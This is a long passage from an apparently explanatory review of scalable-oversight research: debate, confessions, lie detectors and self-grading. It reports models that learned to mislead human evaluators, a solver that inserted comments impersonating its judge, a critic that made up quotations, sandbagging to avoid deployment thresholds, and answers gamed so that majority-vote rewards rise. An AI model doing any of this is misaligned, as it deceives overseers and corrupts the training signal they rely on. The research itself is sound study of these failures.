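Christiano's experiment uses a model that has learned to predict text in English and in French but has not been trained on a large collection of translations. Developers train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words. They leave out questions about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad, as if nobody could check the answers. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. After training, bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone, ideally comparing them with those of a model that was trained on such questions. The test has to withhold questions that people can check, because nobody could grade answers to questions that are truly beyond checking.

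He guessed that this plain version would fail, but thought success much more likely if developers also penalised answers that were implausible or contradicted one another. Somebody who knows no French can still tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer the question of whether the author is angry or sad. With enough such checks, the only models left would be honest ones and ones that give very convincing false answers, and honesty might be easier to learn. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

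In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one reader put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent. The reader argued that training for plausible answers mostly yields plausible answers, and that a model could be coherent and wrong to any degree. Christiano replied that full coherence takes so much work, including understanding what the words mean to people, that there may be few ways to achieve it. The later vault report considers a similar check, which compares a reporter's answers across nearly identical situations. Its breaker responds with a reporter that has learned to look consistent, though the report calls this argument far from watertight.

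The same reader separated optimism about generalization from optimism about scalable oversight. The latter is the view that, with AI help, there will be few or no important questions that people always get wrong. Christiano agreed that a failed experiment would count against optimism about generalization but not against optimism about scalable oversight. He also saw a way to combine the two: if models reliably reported simple facts about the present, people could use those reports as evidence when judging harder matters.

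The experiment would be easier to interpret in a field where the model had no human explanations to copy. Christiano suggests a system that plays the computer game StarCraft and has to explain what is happening without having read about the game. Honest answers on a category withheld from training would be good evidence for the optimists, especially if the model had trained on only a few categories, because the step from what people can check to what they can't may happen only once. Bad answers would be harder to interpret, because Christiano expected early models to fail for more mundane reasons than simulating a human. Pessimists would need a model that uses a fact to make predictions but, when asked about it, answers as a mistaken person would.

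*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an informal experiment that bears on whether honesty is a single trait that training can strengthen. Models were trained on true or false final answers, then tested on unrelated measures of honesty, including questions about Chinese state censorship. Training changed the models in the same way whether the answers were true or false. This is weak evidence that honesty doesn't transfer easily from one task to another, because a different kind of training might have had a different effect.

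### What an honest model still does not know

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) imagine a "truth serum for AIs" that makes a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, and they think it would be a major boon. In the vault example, the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, so an honest reporter would say so, and the human simulator would no longer be a concern. Assuming that a model is honest therefore means assuming that this problem is solved.

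The serum cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) therefore does not count a model as dishonest when it cites a nonexistent source that it judges to be real. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true only for a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to guess correctly. In one of their examples, a model that has only measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind may guess wrongly whether the sun was shining.

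The research agent with its ten safety papers could be in either position. If it has noticed that the papers all depend on one assumption, it will say so under the serum, and reviewers can give the evidence less weight. If it sincerely believes that the papers are independent, it will say that under the serum too, and reviewers will know what it believes but have no way to tell that it is wrong.

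## Experiments on raters who know less than the model, alone and with help

Researchers can't count the errors that reviewers miss on a task where nobody knows the right answer, so they imitate such tasks with ones whose answers they already have. They put the rater at a disadvantage, for example by setting a short time limit or using a smaller model as the judge, and then compare the ratings with the known answers. Bowman and colleagues formalised one version, called "sandwiching", in which non-experts with help from an AI model try to match the performance of experts.

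These experiments can show whether a rater's ignorance lets errors into training, and whether some form of help prevents this. But the researchers decide how ignorant the rater is, so the results can't show how serious the problem will be on superhuman tasks.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied people who rated a model's work without help. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only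 if it passed all of them. The model for each task was small, with 7 billion parameters.

Training used automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, Wen and colleagues first observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The verdicts from this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

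Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per reading question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
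|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

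The trained models made different mistakes. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

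Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with ordinary rewards, the detector did little better than guessing. One explanation is that this model had no internal record that its programs were wrong, though one detector's failure can't establish that.

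### The dispute over the missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the training half of this experiment. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages very short during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. In those examples, the model could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, each of their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

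They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward rose with it. In another run, they kept the other changes but again cut the trained model's passages short and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

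Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team considered the limited information part of the design, since human judges often can't see everything either. Chandna's team did not repeat the human ratings. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not retrain a model on that task. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

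This dispute does not undermine the human ratings. The evaluators, who could consult the passage, accepted more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. But the size of the effect is not a reliable guide to ordinary training. The experiment is also a poor model of a knowledgeable system with an ignorant rater, because for most reading questions the system had too little text to work out the answer itself.

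The repaired version fits the argument for oversight quite well. Once the rater had the information it needed to recognise right answers, the model learned to find them in training. The researchers could supply that information here by showing the reward model the passage, but on a superhuman task they would not know what to supply.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides stronger evidence that training exploits a weak rater, though the rater was an AI system. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The paper also tests a form of help called debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise errors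 they could not find alone, by having an opponent point them out.

Kenton and colleagues recount that earlier tests of debate gave mixed results. In 2022, reading short debates about QuALITY passages did not significantly improve people's judgments of the answers. Later studies found gains when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and less consistent gains otherwise. Most of this work measured how well judges did with debates from existing models, whereas the 2026 experiment used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters.

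The task was mathematics at roughly the level of the AIME competition. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both the solver and the critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and solved about two-thirds of the problems when asked to do them itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

Each debate had three steps:

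1. The solver reasoned in private and then wrote a solution.
2. The critic read the question and the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique of limited length.
3. The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

The judge did not see either side's private reasoning or the reference answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers compared this with training the solver on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. They also trained a solver on the correct answers as an approximate upper limit. The other two methods used those answers only for measurement.

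To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. The score is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, its score is 0.61. If the solver then learns to get 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones accepted, the approval rate rises from 72 to 96 per cent, but the judge's score falls to 0.20.

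Something similar happened without the critic. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, and accuracy declined after an early peak. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Unlike the reading experiment, this one used a capable model that had everything it needed to solve the problems.

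With the critic, the judge's score held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues express the gain as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which here means the share of the distance between the two comparison methods that debate covered:

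(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45 per cent.

The gain is about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

The evidence comes from only eight training runs: three without a critic, four with one (under different word limits or prompts) and one on correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training alone could delay a decline, so the critic may not explain all of the stability. However, a critic that did not train alongside the solver brought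 no benefit in preliminary trials, which suggests that the critic's own learning matters.

Kenton and colleagues also found that solvers trained on the judge's verdicts kept most of their gain in reward on new problems, while solvers trained on correct answers lost more of theirs. The difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the problems. Their explanation is that a trick that persuades the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a rater's mistakes may be easier to learn than the task itself.

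### What the critic learned to do

The critic helped partly for the wrong reasons. Its usual instructions told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But training rewarded it for winning, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

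The reward could also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before, presumably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They note that this was a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model learned in training.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic helped more than it had with the stronger judge, and adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, helped further. With that turn, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique. The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the solver replied in capital letters and the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the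 solver of misreading the problem.

In a separate test, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so. When it was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge seldom changed its assessment. An honest model may correctly report that a solution is wrong, but the report improves the training signal only if the judge responds to it.

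Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and co-workers in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

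Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to evaluate one at a time. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

The main limitation is that none of the tasks were fuzzy. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, which a judge may be able to work out for itself, and Kenton and colleagues expect a persuasive but wrong argument to be harder to detect on tasks without one. Even in mathematics, they scored only the final answer, so a correct result reached by faulty reasoning counted as a success. The judge and the debaters also had similar designs and training, unlike a person and a superhuman system.

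### Errors that neither debater can find

A critic can help a judge only by pointing to something the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a critic may be unable to do this even when the critic knows that an argument is wrong. In their experiments, people debated physics questions before human judges. A debater divided a claim into smaller claims, the opponent objected to one of these, and the debate continued on that point until it was small enough for the judge to decide. The judge therefore never had to read the whole argument, but the honest debater had to know where to object.

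One illustration of the difficulty is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, though nobody knows what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Dividing the claims into narrower ranges doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

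The judge cannot simply believe an honest debater who says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases one side claims that the argument is reliable, the other claims that it contains an error, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking 20 steps at random will miss it 98 per cent of the time, so the flawed argument would pass the inspection almost as often as a sound one.

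In the RSA-2048 case, the honest debater might persuade the judge that the opponent's claims depend on a search known to be hard. The physics arguments contained no such clue, and Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To construct one, the debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds like one an honest debater would make. The claim must probably be true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way and repeats the process until the argument contains false steps that neither side can identify.

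Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. In their examples, honest arguments had about 30 claims with less than half of the structure written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single small claim to favour the right side. Experts can be justifiably confident in a conclusion without being able to write down reasoning that a layperson could check, because their confidence may rest on years of experience.

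This can happen even when every model is honest. The research agent with its ten papers might build a long argument in good faith with one faulty step, and a second honest model might recognise that the conclusion is wrong without being able to identify the error. The reviewers would then have two honest models that disagreed. If they knew that the second model was better informed, they could accept its answer, but they would be trusting its judgement rather than checking it.

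### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a partial mathematical solution. The critic, now called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

The other debater, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover then divides the question into q smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. The prover may say that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, and earns a reward if the new probabilities support this. Next, the prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. After d levels of division, a human judges a claim directly. If the estimator gave this claim a probability of p, the prover's reward in the final round is

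s × (human verdict − p),

where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets s to +1 to say that p is too low, to −1 to say that it is too high, and to 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion a probability of 0, because the argument fails if any claim is false. If the prover picks a claim and says that 0.9 is too low, the human will find it true nine times out of ten, for a gain of 0.1, and false one time in ten, for a loss of 0.9. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from the obfuscation, even though the estimator never finds the false claim.

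The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover who meets certain conditions can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average for almost every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. Wrong answers therefore cost the prover reward. A second theorem covers training that settles into an equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε can be small.

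ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in the claims that support it. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of those studies, which is a sixth of the total, would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1 per cent risks can add up to 10 per cent. With three levels of division, a useful training signal needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates in the first case and 10³ = 1,000 in the second.

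The honest prover's guarantee holds only if the prover knows the correct answer to every smaller claim and has a way to divide the question that keeps ρ low. If no such division exists, the protocol may reject a true conclusion. The limit on a dishonest prover's payoff does not depend on this condition, so the protocol errs on the side of safety. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each claim separately.

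A larger limitation is that the theorem doesn't show that training will find a suitable estimator. The proof shows that one of limited size exists, but it constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing guesses with the true answers, and computing those answers would take an exponential amount of computation. Training might find one another way. The guarantee also covers only average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong about individual questions.

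The proof also assumes that the human's verdict in the final round is correct, and the paper leaves systematic human errors to future work. This assumption could fail in the research agent's case. If the last claim is that two of the agent's papers are independent, and no expert can tell whether they are, then there is no reliable verdict to check the estimator's probability against.

### Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks

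In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that Anthropic's researchers spent "a good chunk" of 2025 trying to extend scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks, without making much progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason bring no improvement.

If that guess is right, the experimental design has a weakness, as do the methods. Researchers need trusted labels to measure whether oversight works. People may agree on labels most easily when they can judge a piece of work at a glance, as with a photograph of a bus, but a debate adds little in such cases. Debate may be most helpful on tasks for which nobody has trusted labels. A method could then fail the available tests and still be useful elsewhere, but nobody would have evidence that it was.

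Leike thinks automated alignment research can begin before there is a solution. He argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, including scalable oversight, where they use the performance gap recovered. He also thinks developers need only build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still read that model's work, and the model could then help with the harder problem. This reduces how much oversight developers need at first, but it works only if they can recognise good research when they read it. Reviewers who can read all ten of the research agent's papers may still misjudge what the papers show together.

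Researchers may not find a way to provide the better oversight that training needs. Debate has so far improved training in settings where researchers could check every answer, and its strongest guarantee depends on an estimator that nobody yet knows how to build. If no oversight method works for a task, a developer can train on ratings that may be wrong, or leave the task out and rely on what the model learns from easier ones.

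## Experiments on models that report on or grade their own work

Developers might be able to avoid the need for scalable oversight by asking an honest model whether its work is good and training on its reply. The model's reasoning can include doubts and shortcuts that don't appear in the finished answer, so it may have more information about the quality of its work than any rater does. Asking takes little effort, and the replies should become more reliable as models improve. Anyone who accepts that the model is honest has no obvious reason to doubt its assessment of its own work.

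For a model to oversee its own work, it has to keep reporting what it knows even when the report affects its score, and it has to know enough to tell sound work from flawed work. Experiments with confessions and lie detectors mainly test whether the model reports its faults, while experiments in which a model grades itself test whether it can recognise them.

### A separate reward for confessing

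*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to report on their own answers. After the model responds to a request, another message asks it for a "confession", which lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether the answer achieved it, and mentions any uncertainties or conflicts. Another AI model judges the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained by misbehaving.

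The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50 per cent chance of getting a cheat past the reward model. Training then favours cheating. Confessing, however, doesn't require solving the task. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time, honesty gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. A model that cheated on purpose can easily show how it did so, and checking one stated fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

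One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a prescribed number of words, and it learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was correct. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing when answers broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions about whether it had followed the rule, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. In one case the model labelled the opening sentence of a letter "(12)" and then admitted in its confession that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

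This result supports the counterclaim, because a rater too weak to judge the work was still good enough to train honest reports about it. But word counts suit the method unusually well, because the judge can easily confirm a fault once a confession points to a particular sentence. On a hard fuzzy task, confirming a confession may be as difficult as judging the answer. If the research agent confessed that two of its ten papers shared a hidden assumption, a judge who could not see the connection might accept that confession less often than a confident denial.

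Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training, on tests of several kinds of misbehaviour outside the training data. After training, the model was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had made it fail an objective. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent. In most of the cases counted as failures on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

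### Flaws the model does not know about

Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter attributes to confusion every observed case in which GPT-5 failed to report a violation. These findings are reassuring about scheming, but confessions cannot reveal when an honest model has misunderstood its task, because the model will sincerely report that it did the task well.

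A confession also covers only the questions in its format. Barak and colleagues say that it may miss "unknown-unknowns", and that a model's unstructured written reasoning may be better at revealing them. In its confession, the research agent might list "assess the combined strength of the evidence" as an objective and mark it as achieved. A reviewer could ask whether the papers share an assumption, but would first have to suspect that they do.

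Honest reports can still help a lot. In the earlier example, raters rewarded 420 of 1,000 outputs, of which 180 were sound and 240 had flaws the raters couldn't see. Suppose the model detects and reports the flaws in 120 of those outputs, and the developers withdraw the reward for them. Of the 300 outputs still rewarded, 60 per cent are sound, up from 43 per cent. The other 120 flawed outputs keep their reward, and the model honestly but mistakenly reports that they are sound, which may make raters less likely to check them again.

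Repeating this in every round of the same rough model of training gives the following shares of sound work:

| Rounds of training | Without self-reports | With self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 12 | 19% | 32% |
| 20 | 9% | 17% |

The model still ends up worse than it began, but this takes nineteen rounds instead of twelve. The remaining flaws always pass, and raters still mistakenly reject a tenth of the sound work. A model that learned to recognise more of its flaws during training would do better.

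### When a confession costs something

The calculation assumes that the model keeps confessing after its confessions start to lower its score. OpenAI's experiment did not test this, because confessing did not lower the reward for the answer. That arrangement encourages honest confessions, but they do not correct the training signal for the answer, so the model that added false word counts continued to earn rewards for them.

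Suppose a model earns 1 for a flawed answer if nobody notices the flaw, and another 1 if a judge accepts its report on that answer. The judge accepts a true confession 90 per cent of the time and a false denial 50 per cent of the time. With separate rewards, confessing earns an average of 1.9 and denying earns 1.5. If a confession cancels the answer's reward, confessing earns only 0.9 and denying still earns 1.5. Developers could make confessing the better choice again by making the reward for an accepted report more than 2.5 times as large as the reward for the answer. This works only because the judge accepts true confessions more often than false denials. If it accepted both equally often, no increase would be large enough.

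Developers could instead use the reduced reward only to train the answer, and train the confession on honesty alone. Hiding a fault would then not directly increase the confession's reward. But training would still favour answers for which the model confesses no fault, which include both sound work and work with flaws it can't recognise.

The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. OpenAI's researchers used separate examples to train confessions and ordinary tasks. Confessions may therefore be more useful for finding problems after training than for replacing ratings during it.

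### The trusted reviewers behind a lie detector

Developers can also reward honesty by checking for lies while they label the training data, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they sent suspicious responses to trusted reviewers. Their detector was a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity during responses labelled truthful or deceptive. With the detector set to catch 99 per cent of deceptive responses, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest.

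Another version rejected flagged responses automatically, without trusted reviewers during labelling, and worked almost as well. It still needed the labelled examples to train the detector, and it depended on the detector flagging few honest responses.

For a task that nobody can judge, developers would probably have to train the detector on other material. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with two other datasets, one of them the MASK benchmark. With the detectors set to catch 90 per cent of deceptive responses, the share of honest responses they wrongly flagged rose from 0.3 per cent to between 3.7 and 14 per cent for a Llama model, and from 1.9 to between 43 and 67 per cent for a Qwen model. The original test was also somewhat artificial, because the conversation always contained enough information to identify the lie. The study therefore offers a way to get more use out of a limited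 number of trustworthy judgements, but developers would still need some to train the detector.

### Labels that fit together

If a model already knows which answers are right, developers might be able to draw out that knowledge without any ratings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this at Anthropic with models that had learned only to continue text. (Jiaxin Wen also led the study of evaluators with three or ten minutes.) Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together. Given many claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, it labels each one true or false so as to maximise

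α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

P is the probability the model gives a label after seeing the others, and α sets the weight of this first term. The term is high when all the labels follow a single idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. Two different answers to the same problem count as a contradiction if both are labeled "true". The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it can recover from an early mistake. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

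On school mathematics, training on the model's own labels gave an accuracy of 77.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for training on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the model's own labels gave 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for crowdworkers' labels.

The result most favourable to self-grading came from a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, the model had to say which was more likely to have been written by a man. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time. The model reached about 80 per cent after training on its own labels, almost the same as with correct labels, and did much worse after training on the human labels. Inaccurate human labels were therefore keeping the model from using knowledge it already had. The researchers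 could measure accuracy because the bloggers had stated their gender.

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they do not measure how often the assistants were right.

The method failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, so its labels were no better than guesses. Wen, Ankner and colleagues conclude that the method can draw out only concepts already prominent in the model. They also expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended, perhaps with the help of scalable oversight.

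Agreement among labels is evidence of truth only if the model is already roughly right about the subject. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result, that methods that search for consistent labels succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. A model trained on physics from before 1887 would not meet this condition for questions about the aether. Claims that light needs a medium fit well with one another and with the rest of the period's physics, so these methods would probably label them true.

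### Consistency with something other than truth

Labels can also fit together because they follow some other pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which such a pattern was likely to stand out to the model. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features stand out less to a model. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning.

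Canavan and colleagues also included questions with no correct answer, mixing mathematics problems with claims about what governments ought to do. The methods they tried were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, whereas a useful method would have been uncertain about the politics. A developer who relied on the model's confidence to identify questions beyond its knowledge could therefore be misled.

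The tests did not cover every method, and the mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial. Canavan and colleagues replaced the method that looks for consistent labels with a related one that takes less compute. Their larger concern is that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no right answers to check against.

### Rewarding the most common answer

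A simpler form of self-grading is to have the model answer the same question many times and reward whichever answer is most common. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model produced 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each solution whose final answer matched the most common one.

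On two of three sets of training problems, the model's best results essentially matched those of training on correct answers. At its peak, this self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on separate competition problems. On the third and hardest set, it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance of training on correct answers, but accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed that its answers agreed with each other.

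*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model answering science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after deriving the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward. Training had taught it to report an answer that contradicted its own correct working. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found sharp declines in three models trained on majority votes, though a method that used rephrased questions remained stable.

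Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the collapse by stopping training before it happened. They chose when to stop by testing the model on problems with known answers, and needed such answers for only 1 per cent of the training set. Two other methods had some success without known answers. Training lasted longer when they used only the third of the problems on which the model's answers agreed most often, and results stayed stable when they took the majority answers from the original model instead of updating them during training. These remedies stop the model from changing its answers merely to produce agreement, but they don't correct a majority answer that was wrong from the start.

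Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate that problem from the bad luck of a small sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. With m attempts, the chance that the majority is wrong is

at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) if ρ is above ½, and at least 1 − exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) if ρ is below ½.

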